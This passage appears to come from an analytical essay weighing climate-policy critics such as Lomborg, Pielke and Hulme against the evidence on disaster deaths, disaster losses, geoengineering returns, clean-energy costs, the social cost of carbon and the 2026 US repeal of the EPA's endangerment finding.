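Lomborg often points out that floods, droughts, storms, wildfires and extreme temperatures kill far fewer people than they did a century ago. In EM-DAT, an international disaster database, average deaths fell from nearly half a million a year in the 1920s to under 20,000 in the 2010s, although the world's population nearly quadrupled. Starting in the 1920s exaggerates the decline, because most of that decade's deaths came from two famines, in Soviet Russia and China, that war and politics made worse. But the decline is still large when measured from the 1970s, when these disasters killed more than 50,000 people a year, according to the World Meteorological Organization's 2021 atlas of disaster losses.

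The number of deaths depends on three things:

deaths = hazard × people exposed × share of those people who die

If storms became 20% more dangerous while better protection cut the share who die by 80%, deaths would fall by 76% for the same number of people exposed, and the death toll alone would not show that storms had worsened.

Protection has improved about that much. *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* (Giuseppe Formetta and Luc Feyen, 2019) found that the death rate among people exposed to these hazards fell by a factor of 6.5 between the 1980s and 2007–2016. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970. Cyclone Sidr, which was at least as strong, killed about 3,400 there in 2007 by the official count, after the country had built shelters and a warning system.

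Some hazards have grown. The IPCC's 2021 report found that extreme heat had become more frequent and intense over most land since 1950. Heavy rain had also become more frequent and intense over most land with enough data to show a trend, but the IPCC had low confidence in any long-term trend in the total number of tropical cyclones. In *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025), more than 85 scientists rejected the US Energy Department review's claim of no trends in extreme weather as misleading or wrong.

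Lomborg's figures refute the claim that weather kills more and more people, and they are good evidence that adaptation works. They cannot show that warming is harmless, because deaths might have fallen further without it. The database also misses most deaths from heat, because death certificates rarely list heat as the cause.

### Disaster losses adjusted for wealth

Economic losses, by contrast, rose about sevenfold between the 1970s and the 2010s, according to the same atlas. News reports often present such figures as a measure of climate change. The US government's list of disasters costing at least a billion dollars, for example, grew from about three a year in the 1980s to 28 in 2023. The list adjusts for inflation but not for the houses people have since built in the path of storms.

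Pielke helped develop a method, called normalisation, that estimates what an old disaster would cost today:

normalised loss = original loss × rise in prices × growth in wealth per person × growth in population

In a hypothetical example, a 1926 storm that did $100 million of damage would do $140 billion today if prices had risen 14-fold, wealth per person fivefold and the local population 20-fold. In 2018 Jessica Weinkle, Pielke and colleagues applied this adjustment to hurricanes that struck the continental United States from 1900 to 2017. They found no significant trend in adjusted losses, which matched the lack of a trend in hurricanes reaching the coast. Pielke later reviewed 54 such studies of various disasters and countries and found little evidence that climate change had contributed to the rise in losses.

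Other researchers have found that climate change contributes to hurricane losses. Francisco Estrada, Wouter Botzen and Richard Tol, who is often grouped with the critics, estimated in 2015 that it might account for 2–12% of normalised US hurricane losses in 2005. Aslak Grinsted and colleagues (2019) expressed each hurricane's damage as the area of total destruction that would cause the same loss. By that measure, the most damaging hurricanes were becoming more frequent at a rate of 330% a century, though Pielke disputes the damage data they used.

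Normalisation usually assumes that an old storm would do the same proportional damage to modern buildings, many of which are stronger. It may therefore overstate old losses and hide a rise in the hazard, which would favour the critics. Hurricane losses also vary so much from year to year that a real trend takes a very long time to detect. Ryan Crompton, Pielke and John McAneney calculated in 2011 that the effect of warming projected by climate models would take between 120 and 550 years to become detectable in US losses. The lack of a trend over 118 years is therefore to be expected even if the models are right.

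Studies of single events avoid some of this noise. Benjamin Strauss and colleagues (2021) estimated that human-caused sea-level rise added about $8 billion to the roughly $60 billion of damage from Hurricane Sandy in 2012. An effect of that size matters to New York but would not be detectable in a century of national damage totals.

Pielke is right that losses have grown mostly because wealth has grown, and the IPCC took a similar view in a 2012 report on extreme events. It said that researchers had not attributed the trend in adjusted losses to climate change, but had not excluded a role for it either. Critics who quote only the first half of that finding present an unanswered question as good news. Pielke himself does not go that far, and told the US Senate's budget committee that climate change posed significant risks (Pielke, 2023).

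### Does cold kill more people than heat?

Qi Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, estimated that cold contributed to about 4.6 million deaths a year between 2000 and 2019, and heat to about 490,000. Over those two decades, the share of deaths linked to cold fell by 0.51 percentage points, while the share linked to heat rose by 0.21. Lomborg concluded that warming was saving 166,000 lives a year. But the researchers had not separated the effect of warming from that of better heating, housing and health care, so their figures do not support his conclusion.

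In these studies, "cold" means any temperature below the one at which the fewest people die. In temperate countries, that temperature is warmer than most days of the year. Most of the deaths attributed to cold come from the many mildly cool days rather than from hard frosts.

The relevant figure for climate policy is how many deaths each further degree of warming adds or prevents, and it can't be worked out from the present totals. Suppose a city has 1,000 deaths a year from cold and 100 from heat. If one degree of warming cut the cold deaths by 5% and raised the heat deaths by 60%, it would prevent 50 deaths and cause 60. Total deaths would rise by 10 a year, even though cold would still kill nearly six times as many people as heat.

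The effect of warming on deaths varies by region. Antonio Gasparrini and colleagues (2017) projected temperature-related deaths in 451 places in 23 countries, without allowing for adaptation. By the 2090s, under RCP8.5, the net change ranged from a fall equal to 1.2% of all deaths in Australia to a rise equal to 12.7% in South-East Asia. Modellers have now dropped RCP8.5, so the larger figure is too high as a forecast. The regional pattern is more reliable. Cool, rich countries may see little net change or a slight fall in deaths, while deaths rise in hot and mostly poorer ones.

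The critics do have a good point about energy prices. Janjala Chirakijja, Seema Jayachandran and Pinchuan Ong estimated that cheaper natural gas prevented about 11,000 winter deaths a year in the United States after 2005. A climate policy that makes heating unaffordable can kill people, and governments should count those deaths.

### What did the scientific assessments say?

Many of the most frightening claims came from outside the IPCC's reports. In 2018 the IPCC reported that holding warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. The Guardian reported this under a headline giving the world 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe, and some campaigners treated 2030 as the date of the catastrophe itself. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC in 2019 that climate change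 would kill six billion people this century, although no IPCC report contains a similar claim.

Projected temperatures have come down, and warming of 3°C is now more likely than 4 or 5°C. But in its 2022 report, the IPCC judged the risks at any given level of warming to be higher than it had in earlier reports.

### Hulme's case against emergency politics

Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who spent much of his career in climate research, objects to alarm for political reasons. In a 2019 essay he argued that declaring a climate emergency is dangerous because it encourages governments to put one goal above all others and cut short democratic debate. His 2023 book *Climate Change Isn't Everything* criticises "climatism", his term for the habit of explaining complicated events such as the Syrian civil war mainly by the climate. In October 2025 he endorsed all three "truths" in Gates's memo.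 He argued that climate change is a real but relative risk that does not threaten humanity's existence, that global temperature is a poor target for policy, and that governments should pursue a wider set of goals, such as the UN's goals for health, poverty and nature.

Hulme's argument does not depend on warming being mild. A government that judges every decision by its effect on temperature may do more harm than good by refusing to finance a gas plant in a country where people still cook over wood.

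Hausfather's reply to Gates, reprinted as Skeptical Science's *On the Gates climate memo*, also answers part of Hulme's case. Hausfather agrees that climate change will not end humanity and warns against using "existential threat" loosely. But warming that is expected to reach 2.7°C could instead reach 3.7°C, or even more than 4°C, because nobody knows exactly how sensitive the climate is or how much carbon dioxide land and oceans will keep absorbing. He therefore treats emission cuts as a hedge against more warming than expected.

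By his September 2026 figures, current policies give a nearly even chance of exceeding 3°C by 2100, about a 3% chance of exceeding 4°C by then, and a one in four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, objects to the use of 2150. The scenarios extend emissions beyond 2100 by simple rules, without modelling the economy, and the extended high scenario emits about as much by 2150 as RCP8.5 did by 2100. Pielke sees this as a way of quietly reviving RCP8.5. He is right that nobody can forecast the energy system of 2150, so the odds for that year deserve little weight. The odds for 2100 do not depend on the extension, but they assume the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity and would be lower if Lewis's lower estimate were right.

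A 3% chance of 4°C of warming is a good reason to cut emissions further than the central estimate alone would justify. It does not require governments to suspend ordinary politics, so Hulme's warning about emergency powers stands. His advice to give up temperature as a target is weaker, because measures of health and poverty show how people are living now. A government that tracked only those measures would not notice a growing risk of 4°C until much of the warming was unavoidable.

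## Were research, adaptation and geoengineering better investments?

Lomborg recommended clean-energy research, adaptation and research into geoengineering instead of steep emission cuts. The record since 2009 supports spending more on research and adaptation. It does not support his advice to withhold subsidies from solar and wind power until research had made them cheap, because the subsidies did much to bring the price down.

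### The 2009 ranking

In September 2009, three months before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen, Lomborg's centre gathered five economists at Georgetown University in Washington. Jagdish Bhagwati, Thomas Schelling, Vernon Smith and Nancy Stokey had served on the 2004 panel, and Finn Kydland was new. Schelling, Smith and Kydland were Nobel laureates. According to the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus on Climate*, the five were asked how the world could best spend up to $250 billion a year for ten years on reducing the harm from warming. They compared climate policies only with one another, not with health and nutrition programmes as in 2004.

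| Rating | Ranks | Proposals, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1–4 | Research into marine cloud whitening; energy research; research into stratospheric aerosols; carbon storage research |
| Good | 5–6 | Planning for adaptation; research into capturing carbon dioxide from the air |
| Fair | 7–9 | Technology transfers; forests; cleaner stoves in poor countries |
| Poor | 10–12 | Methane cuts; cleaner diesel vehicles; $20 carbon tax in rich countries |
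| Very poor | 13–15 | Global carbon taxes of $0.50, $3 and $68 |

The six proposals rated good or better would cost about $110 billion a year, less than half the budget.

A carbon tax of 50 cents a tonne did surprisingly badly. Richard Tol, who wrote the paper on carbon taxes, used his own integrated assessment model, FUND, which put the social cost of carbon at only $2 per tonne of carbon, or about 55 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide, so almost any tax looked too high. Yet in the same paper he surveyed other economists' estimates and found medians of $14 per tonne of carbon or more, enough to justify the $3 tax. In a reply to a question, printed in *Criticism of "Copenhagen Consensus on Climate" 2009* on the critical website Lomborg-errors, Tol confirmed that the $2 came from FUND and that the survey suggested a considerably higher figure.

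The panel wrote that gradual, well-designed carbon cuts could reduce emissions substantially at low cost. The energy research plan it ranked second also included a carbon tax of $5 a tonne, ten times the tax that the panel rated very poor. The bottom rankings are therefore weak evidence against a moderate carbon tax.

### How cloud whitening came to return thousands of dollars per dollar

Unmanned ships would whiten low clouds over the ocean by spraying fine droplets of seawater into them. The salt gives water vapour more particles to condense on, and the cloud then reflects more sunlight. Bickel and Lane, in *An Analysis of Climate Engineering as a Response to Climate Change*, estimated that 284 ships could offset 1 watt per square metre of warming if they treated half of the suitable clouds. They priced each ship at $3 million and assumed the fleet would be replaced every ten years. Two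 centuries of ships, starting in 2025, would have a present cost of $0.9 billion.

To estimate the benefits, they subtracted the same 1 watt from the warming in Nordhaus's DICE model. The combined cost of climate damage and emission cuts fell by $6.3 trillion, from $18.2 trillion to $11.9 trillion.

| Warming offset, watts per square metre | Ships | Present cost | Present benefit | Benefit per dollar |
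|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 284 | $0.9 billion | $6.3 trillion | about $7,200 |
| 2 | 830 | $2.6 billion | $11.0 trillion | about $4,300 |
| 3 | 1,881 | $5.8 billion | $14.0 trillion | about $2,400 |

Bickel and Lane summed this up as a return of around 5,000 to 1, but the only cost they counted was the ships. They described possible side effects at length without including them in the ratio. For example, they noted that if reflecting sunlight weakened the Indian monsoon and cut the farm output that depends on it by a tenth, the loss would be $4.5–9 billion. A loss of $9 billion every year, discounted at their rates, would reduce the return on the smallest fleet from about 7,200 to about 70.

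If one omitted cost can change the answer a hundredfold, the original figure shows little more than the low cost of the ships, though a return of 70 would still be excellent. Bickel and Lane thought cloud whitening less likely than other methods to disturb the monsoon. Writing on RealClimate, the climate scientist Alan Robock pointed to a modelling study in which whiter clouds over the South Atlantic caused severe drought in the Amazon. He also objected that Bickel and Lane had ignored the cost of ocean acidification, which continues as long as carbon dioxide builds up. In their own results, the largest fleet leads governments to delay emission cuts, leaving 50 parts per million more carbon dioxide in the air by 2105.

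Roger Pielke Jr., whom Lomborg's centre had asked to review the estimate, accused Bickel and Lane of "precision without accuracy". In *Geoengineering Give and Take* (Pielke, 2009), he argued that anyone who believed such numbers would recommend using the technology at once, but Bickel and Lane recommended only more research. They replied that side effects might still reverse the result and that only research could show whether they would. That is a good reason to do the research, but it also means that the ratio cannot yet guide a decision to deploy.

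The largest omission is what would happen if the spraying stopped. The carbon dioxide would still be in the air, so the warming that the ships had held back would return quickly, an effect known as termination shock. In a run without emission cuts, the largest fleet kept the world 1.9°C cooler by 2105. DICE bases damage on temperature, not the rate of warming, and Bickel and Lane assumed that the cooling would never be interrupted. They acknowledged both points but did not include the risk in their ratio.

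Researchers still disagree about how much that risk matters. Parker (2018) objects that most researchers have modelled the worst case, in which a large amount of cooling ends suddenly and permanently, although operators could phase it out slowly or restore it after a break. An earlier analysis found that aerosols failed a cost-benefit test as a complete replacement for emission cuts. Bickel and Agrawal re-examined that analysis and found that aerosols might pass under other conditions. A New Scientist article, *Solar geoengineering could halve the economic cost of climate change*, describes a study in which stopping geoengineering does more damage than unchecked warming. Estrada (2026) argues that earlier economic assessments had no formal way of pricing termination shock or the disasters that such rapid warming might trigger.

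Lomborg gave the public a much simpler account. In Project Syndicate's *Global Warming's Cheap, Effective Solution*, he wrote that 1,900 ships costing $9 billion could cancel this century's warming and produce about $2,000 of benefits per dollar spent, and that many of the risks had been "overstated". The panel had endorsed only research, partly to identify those risks.

The panel also gave a better reason for the research, which does not depend on the ratio. Geoengineering works fast, so it could be crucial if an unlikely but extreme outcome began. This is an argument for policy that addresses tail risk, yet most of these economists had sat on the panel that ranked Cline's value-at-risk tax last. Bickel and Lane proposed spending $750 million a year on research into reflecting sunlight and capturing carbon dioxide, a small premium for insurance against a disaster.

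Governments have paid little of that premium. In 2009 Robock wrote that nobody had ever brightened a cloud with sea salt. Australian scientists began spraying seawater over the Great Barrier Reef in 2020. In 2024, however, Harvard University abandoned a planned stratospheric experiment before its first flight, and the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a cloud-brightening trial. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, by contrast, committed about £57 million in 2025 to research that included small outdoor tests. Estrada's work shows that economists in 2026 are still trying to price a risk that Bickel and Lane left out in 2009.

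### The case for research first

Galiana and Green, two economists at McGill University in Canada, proposed the strategy behind the panel's second choice. They calculated in *An Analysis of a Technology-led Climate Policy* that stabilising the climate would take at least 15 to 20 times as much carbon-free energy as the world then produced. They thought a high carbon price could not bring about the technology needed to supply it, because private firms rarely pay for basic research with distant rewards and no government can guarantee that its successors will keep the price high.

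Galiana and Green proposed spending $100 billion a year on research and development until 2100, financed by a $5 carbon tax. The tax would double every decade to encourage people to adopt new technologies as they became ready. Lomborg described it in Project Syndicate as a low tax that would rise slowly, but starting from $5 in 2010, it would reach $80 by 2050. Galiana and Green opposed subsidies for the owners of wind farms and solar arrays, arguing that such subsidies were often wasteful and did not help solve the main technical problems.

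The table shows their estimates of the climate damage avoided per dollar spent, for three assumptions about how soon the research succeeds.

| Research succeeds | To 2110, at 3% | To 2110, at 4% | To 2200, at 3% | To 2200, at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $2.50 | $1.55 | $7.74 | $3.28 |
| Midway | $2.17 | $1.34 | $7.03 | $2.92 |
| Late | $1.10 | $0.65 | $4.67 | $1.81 |

The return on research, like the return on emission cuts, depends on the discount rate and the period studied. Research loses money if success comes late, the discount rate is 4% and the calculation stops in 2110. The estimates also assume success, since Galiana and Green chose the formula that turns spending into lower emissions. A footnote defines the spending as covering "all stages of innovation and deployment". Their calculation therefore supports investing in better technology, but it cannot show that research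 should come before deployment.

### What happened to the price of clean energy?

Renewable power costs fell faster than Lomborg expected. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that promotes renewables, publishes the average cost of electricity over a plant's life, including construction. The table combines 2025 costs from *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) with IRENA's long-term figures for solar and wind, as reported by SolarQuarter (2026).

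| Technology | Cost in 2025 | Fall since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | $44 per megawatt-hour | 89% |
| Onshore wind | $33 per megawatt-hour | 71% |
| Offshore wind | $78 per megawatt-hour | 63% |
| Grid batteries (four-hour) | $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage | about 95% |

More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant could have.

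In his July 2010 column *Cheaper green energy, better future*, Lomborg put the cost of solar power at about ten times that of fossil fuels. The Project Syndicate version adds that the price had been halving every decade. He thought that $100 billion a year of research could speed this up and make solar cheaper than fossil fuels within 20 to 40 years. Halving every decade would have lowered the price by about 65% between 2010 and 2025. It fell by 89%, or about ninefold, which is most of the tenfold improvement he hoped for, without the research programme he considered necessary.

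Lomborg did better on the energy system as a whole. Lomborg (2013) told the US Congress that the world would still run mainly on fossil fuels in two decades. That remains likely, since they still supply about four-fifths of its energy. He also wrote that year, in a Project Syndicate column, that renewables would "take over the world" once they were cheaper than fossil fuels, but cheap solar power does not by itself replace a steel furnace, a ship's engine or a gas boiler with years of life left.

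Lomborg later objected that solar and wind look cheap only if one ignores the backup they need. The Western Standard, a Canadian news site, quotes him as saying in 2021 that the real price is the cost of the solar plant plus the cost of the fossil-fuel plant. Batteries have weakened this argument. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) reports that solar power with enough storage to run around the clock cost $54–82 per megawatt-hour in 2025 at very sunny sites. Electricity from new gas plants cost more than $100, according to Energy-Storage.news' *IRENA*. Wind with storage cost about $90 in Germany. His argument still has force in places with long dark winters, and wherever a gas plant already exists and needs only fuel.

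### Research or subsidies?

Both research and subsidies lowered costs, and their effects are hard to separate because subsidised sales also pay for research. The best-known attempt to separate them for solar panels is a 2018 study by Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They found that public and private research combined was the largest cause of falling prices between 1980 and 2012, but larger factories became almost as important after 2001. They credited policies that expanded the market with about 60% of the total fall, because growing sales gave companies the money and the motive to do research and build larger factories. For lithium-ion batteries, Trancik and two other colleagues found in 2021 that research, mainly in chemistry and materials, had contributed more than larger factories.

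Gregory Nemet, an American energy-policy scholar, reviewed Galiana and Green's paper for Lomborg's centre and broadly agreed with it, according to the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Fix The Climate*. In his 2019 book *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, he describes research as only the first step. American laboratories developed the technology, German subsidies created a mass market, and Chinese manufacturers made the panels cheap.

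In 2013 Lomborg complained that China sold most of its solar panels to subsidised Western buyers and used few itself. A critic of his at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had already agreed that China exported the vast majority of its panels. Lomborg treated these exports as evidence that solar power could not compete, but they also allowed Chinese factories to grow large enough to make it competitive.

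His favourite precedent, the personal computer, has the same weakness. He argued that it came from government research during the space race, not from subsidies to buyers. But the US government also bought nearly all of the earliest integrated circuits, for missiles and the Apollo spacecraft, at prices few private customers would have paid.

The subsidies may not have been the cheapest way to get cheap solar power. Early buyers paid a great deal for very little electricity, and nobody can know what spending $100 billion a year on research over the same period would have achieved. But the research-first plan depended on the assumption that manufacturers would learn little from deployment until laboratories had produced a breakthrough. That assumption was wrong for solar panels. It is more plausible for technologies that still lack a workable cheap design, such as capturing carbon dioxide from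 the air.

### Research budgets and adaptation

The critics were right that governments spent too little on energy research. Galiana and Green noted that this spending had fallen significantly over the previous 25 years. In November 2015, 20 governments launched Mission Innovation, promising to double their clean-energy research budgets in five years. The fundraising appeal *Crowdfunding for Effective Climate Policy* later reported that many were not on track. The International Energy Agency put public spending on all energy research at about $30 billion in 2019 and nearly $44 billion in 2022, about four-fifths of it for clean energy. The 2022 total was still less than half of what Lomborg had asked for in 2010.

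Adaptation also deserved its high ranking. In 2019 the Global Commission on Adaptation, an international panel that included Bill Gates, estimated that measures such as storm warnings, stronger infrastructure and mangrove protection typically return $2 to $10 for every dollar spent. Bangladesh's cyclone shelters show how much a poor country can achieve. But returns vary by project, and the sea wall in the Marshall Islands was a poor investment by the World Bank's own estimate.

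Adaptation is harder to defend as a reason for making only small emission cuts. The 2009 adaptation paper found that adaptation removed so much of the damage that large cuts were no longer worth their cost. But Lomborg-errors points out that the paper's model left out weather disasters and mostly counted losses to farming and tourism, which people can adjust to more easily. Adaptation also costs more without emission cuts, because each further degree of warming requires higher sea walls.

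Lomborg has kept the same priorities. After the UN climate summit collapsed in November 2026, he told the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten that this was good news and that the world should focus less on targets and more on research, as Lars From reports in *Lomborg* (2026). More research would still help with steel, shipping and long-term storage. But the main obstacles for solar panels, wind turbines and batteries are now the cost of borrowing and the shortage of power lines, which research can do little to fix.

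## Did the critics weaken support for climate policy?

The critics probably reduced support for climate policy, but nobody has measured by how much. In the clearest cases, politicians had chosen their course before they turned to a critic for help. A minister who agrees with a critic may have reached the same view independently. Better evidence of influence would be a record of the minister using the critic's work and some reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different.

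The timing of events rules out some of the credit and blame that people give Lomborg. The US Senate voted 95–0 in July 1997 against signing any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, months before *The Skeptical Environmentalist* appeared in English.

### Lomborg in Denmark and Australia

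Lomborg came closest to political power in his native Denmark. Voters elected a new government in November 2001, and the prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, soon made Lomborg director of a new Environmental Assessment Institute. Olsen and Andersen describe the appointment as a message to Svend Auken, the previous environment and energy minister, who had promoted ambitious climate policies in the 1990s and clashed with Lomborg in public. Fogh Rasmussen's slogan was "The most environment for the money", and Lomborg's cost-benefit method fit it well.

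The prime minister, Fogh Rasmussen, formed his opinions independently of Lomborg. He attacked environmental regulation as "ecototalitarianism" throughout the 1990s and called the fears behind it exaggerated, while Lomborg's first newspaper articles on the subject date from 1998. The new government also cut the environment ministry as part of a wider campaign against official experts. Lomborg gave the government a respectable argument for cuts it would probably have made anyway, and may have made them easier to defend.

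The appointment did not set Danish policy for long. In 2006 Fogh Rasmussen adopted the long-term goal of freeing Denmark from fossil fuels, and the same parties were in power when Copenhagen hosted the UN climate summit of 2009. The Danish state was still funding Lomborg's centre at the time.

In Australia, too, the government weakened climate policy before it offered to support Lomborg's work. Tony Abbott's government repealed the carbon price in July 2014. The following year it offered A$4 million for a research centre at the University of Western Australia that would use Lomborg's methods. Staff and students protested, and the university pulled out within weeks.

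### The official price of a tonne of carbon dioxide

Cost-benefit analysis has affected American policy most directly through the social cost of carbon, which agencies use to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost. For years most agencies used no value, in effect treating it as zero. In 2007 a federal appeals court, ruling on fuel economy standards, held that the value was "certainly not zero".

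In 2010 an Obama administration working group averaged estimates of the social cost of carbon from three integrated assessment models. At a discount rate of 3%, Nordhaus's DICE gave $28 for a tonne emitted in 2010, a British model called PAGE gave $30, and Richard Tol's FUND gave $6. Including FUND lowered the official figure from $29 to $21, or by about a quarter. Few critics have had such a measurable effect on policy. However, agencies then used the $21, and higher figures from later updates, to justify stricter rules on cars, appliances and power plants.

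President Trump disbanded the working group in March 2017. His agencies kept the three models but counted only the damage inside the United States. They also added calculations at a discount rate of 7%, roughly the pre-tax return on private investment. The table gives rounded values for a tonne emitted in 2020, in approximately 2020 dollars.

| Administration | Damage counted | Discount rate | Value per tonne |
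|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | worldwide | 3% | $50 |
| Trump, 2017–2020 | United States only | 3% | $7 |
| Trump, 2017–2020 | United States only | 7% | $1 |
| Biden, 2021 | worldwide | 3% | $51 |
| Biden, 2023 | worldwide | 2% | $190 |
| Trump, from 2025 | estimates withdrawn | | |

Ignoring damage abroad divided the figure by seven, and raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% divided it by about seven again.

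The Biden administration first restored the old method, adjusted for inflation, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then replaced it in 2023. Both sets of estimates include a figure at a 2.5% discount rate, so the causes of the increase can be separated. At that rate, new research on damage and other changes to the models raised the value from $76 to $120. Lowering the rate to 2% raised it again to $190, so each step added about 58%.

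American agencies normally weigh costs and benefits to people in the United States, which is an argument for counting only domestic damage. But if every country did this with a gas that spreads around the world, each would ignore most of the harm it caused, and all would be worse off. In 2020 a federal judge in California rejected a rule on methane leaks partly because officials had counted only domestic damage.

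The critics' influence on these changes is hard to find. Lomborg's Copenhagen panels counted benefits to the whole world, and to poor countries above all, so a figure that leaves out foreigners contradicts his method. He preferred a discount rate of 4 or 5%, not 7%. Trump's agencies could also have used a lukewarmer study available in 2017, in which the Canadian economist Ross McKitrick and two colleagues put Lewis and Curry's low climate sensitivity into two of the models. This cut the social cost of carbon by up to half in DICE and by more than 80% in FUND. The agencies kept the earlier assumptions about sensitivity instead.

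On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. In May the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. Economists who want a lower social cost of carbon gained little from this, because an agency that puts no value on emissions is no longer comparing costs with benefits.

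### The Energy Department's five authors

In 2025 the critics got a much better opportunity. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to regulate a pollutant from new vehicles once it finds that their emissions contribute to air pollution that endangers health or welfare. The agency made such a finding for greenhouse gases in December 2009. Federal limits on these gases from cars, power plants, and oil and gas facilities came to depend on that endangerment finding or on similar ones.

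Chris Wright, the energy secretary and a former gas executive, picked five people to write a critical review of climate science: Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, McKitrick, and two atmospheric scientists from Alabama, John Christy and Roy Spencer. In his foreword, Wright accepts that climate change is real but calls global energy poverty a greater threat, as Lomborg might. The department released the review on 29 July 2025, the day the EPA announced its plan to repeal the finding.

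The EPA relied heavily on the report. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey 2026), a legal analysis of the repeal written for Harvard Law School, describes how the agency used the report to call the 2009 assumptions "unduly pessimistic". The EPA also argued that the earlier analysis had neglected the benefits of warming and that forecasts of warming and its effects were very uncertain.

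Scientists and environmental groups responded quickly. Two groups sued in August, arguing that Wright had set up an advisory committee without following the law on advisory committees. In early September more than 85 scientists, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published their review of the report. On 17 September the National Academies of Sciences, which advise the US government, sent the EPA an assessment concluding that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

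The court case went badly for the department, according to a timeline kept by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. On the day the academies reported, the judge ruled that the advisory-committee law applied to the five authors, whose group Wright had already disbanded. In December the judge ordered the department to release the group's records. On 30 January 2026 he declared that it had broken the rules on open meetings, open records and fair balance. The ruling concerned how the department had run the group, not whether the report's scientific claims were correct.

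The EPA issued the final repeal on 12 February and published it six days later. It wrote that its administrator still had concerns about the science, but that it did "not adopt or rely on" the scientific argument in its proposal. Kranz and colleagues think the agency probably feared that the argument would fail in court. The repeal instead rests on three main legal claims:

- The Clean Air Act covers only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure, which excludes greenhouse gases.
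- A policy of such economic importance needs clearer permission from Congress.
- Limiting emissions from American vehicles would be futile because it would barely affect the climate.

The critics clearly influenced the proposal, since two of the best known helped write the report it relied on. Whether they influenced the outcome is less clear. On the day he took office, before Wright had assembled the report's five authors, Trump ordered the EPA to review whether the finding was lawful. The agency then repealed the finding without relying on the report. The five may have helped make the repeal look respectable for six months, but the legal dispute over their appointment also gave the repeal's opponents a victory.

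Campaigners at the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the two groups that sued, argue that the EPA merely moved its scientific claims into the legal section. They have a point about the futility argument, because nobody can call the effect of emissions trivial without estimating it. But the EPA could make that estimate with an ordinary climate model, without assuming low climate sensitivity or relying on the five authors' views.

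### Where the litigation stands

Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on the day the EPA published it. Twenty-four states, 10 cities and five counties were among those who filed a second petition, according to *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* by the law firm Jones Day (2026). Eighteen young people and a trade group for electric transport have also sued.

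The case has moved slowly. In April, the states and environmental groups asked the EPA to reconsider, complaining that it had added a new technical analysis after public comment had closed. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton 2026) quotes a 22 April court order that postponed any timetable for the main arguments until the judges had dealt with preliminary motions. On 29 July, many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days because of the new futility analysis. By mid-August the court had still not set a timetable, as the sceptical blog Watts Up With That? complained.

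Menton, who supports the repeal, suspects that the court will move slowly enough to give a new Democratic administration a chance to reverse the repeal in 2029. But if the courts accept that the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases, a future president would need a new law from Congress to restore the limits.

### The futility argument

The futility argument is the clearest case of reasoning that the critics and the government share. Lomborg's 2001 estimate that Kyoto would delay warming by only six years came from a 1998 study by the climate scientist Tom Wigley. Patrick Michaels and Chip Knappenberger later made similar calculations for American policies, estimating that President Obama's main plan for power plants would prevent about 0.02°C of warming by 2100.

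Lomborg applied the method to the Paris Agreement in a 2015 article in the journal *Global Policy*. He calculated that everything governments had promised to do by 2030 would lower the temperature in 2100 by 0.05°C, or by 0.17°C if they kept up the effort for the rest of the century. The first figure depends on governments largely abandoning their efforts after 2030, and other modellers found much larger effects. In 2016 researchers at MIT estimated that the Paris pledges would prevent between 0.6 and 1.1°C of warming if countries met them and maintained them until 2100.

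When Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, he said the agreement would reduce warming by only two-tenths of a degree, a "tiny, tiny amount". The claim sounded like Lomborg's, but the White House had taken the figure from older MIT work, which compared the Paris pledges with countries' earlier promises rather than with a world without climate policy. The MIT researchers objected to Trump's use of the figure.

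The EPA made the same kind of calculation for cars and trucks in its 2026 repeal. According to Kranz and colleagues, the agency estimated that emissions from American vehicles would add 0.037°C to global warming and 1.4 centimetres to sea level by 2100. It called this "de minimis", a legal term for something too small to matter. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, says that its 35-page submission helped shape the rule and that the EPA credited modelling consistent with the foundation's analysis. The foundation has an interest in claiming influence, but its submission is at least a documented link to the repeal, and there is no comparable link to Lomborg.

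A small effect can still be worth its cost, because the effect and the cost may both be small compared with the whole problem. Barrage and Nordhaus's damage formula can turn the EPA's 0.037°C into money. Suppose the world would otherwise warm by 3.6°C by 2100:

0.003467 × (3.6² − 3.563²) = 0.0009, or about 0.09% of world output

In an economy the size of today's, that is roughly $100 billion a year. At a discount rate of 4%, $100 billion in 2100 is worth about $5.5 billion now, but the loss would recur every year and the economy of 2100 should be much larger. Most of the damage would fall outside the United States. The 0.037°C also represents all emissions from American vehicles, and the limits that the EPA repealed would have prevented only part of them. Whether those limits were worth having depends on how these benefits, and any savings on fuel and health care, compare with the cost of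 cleaner vehicles, not on the temperature change alone.

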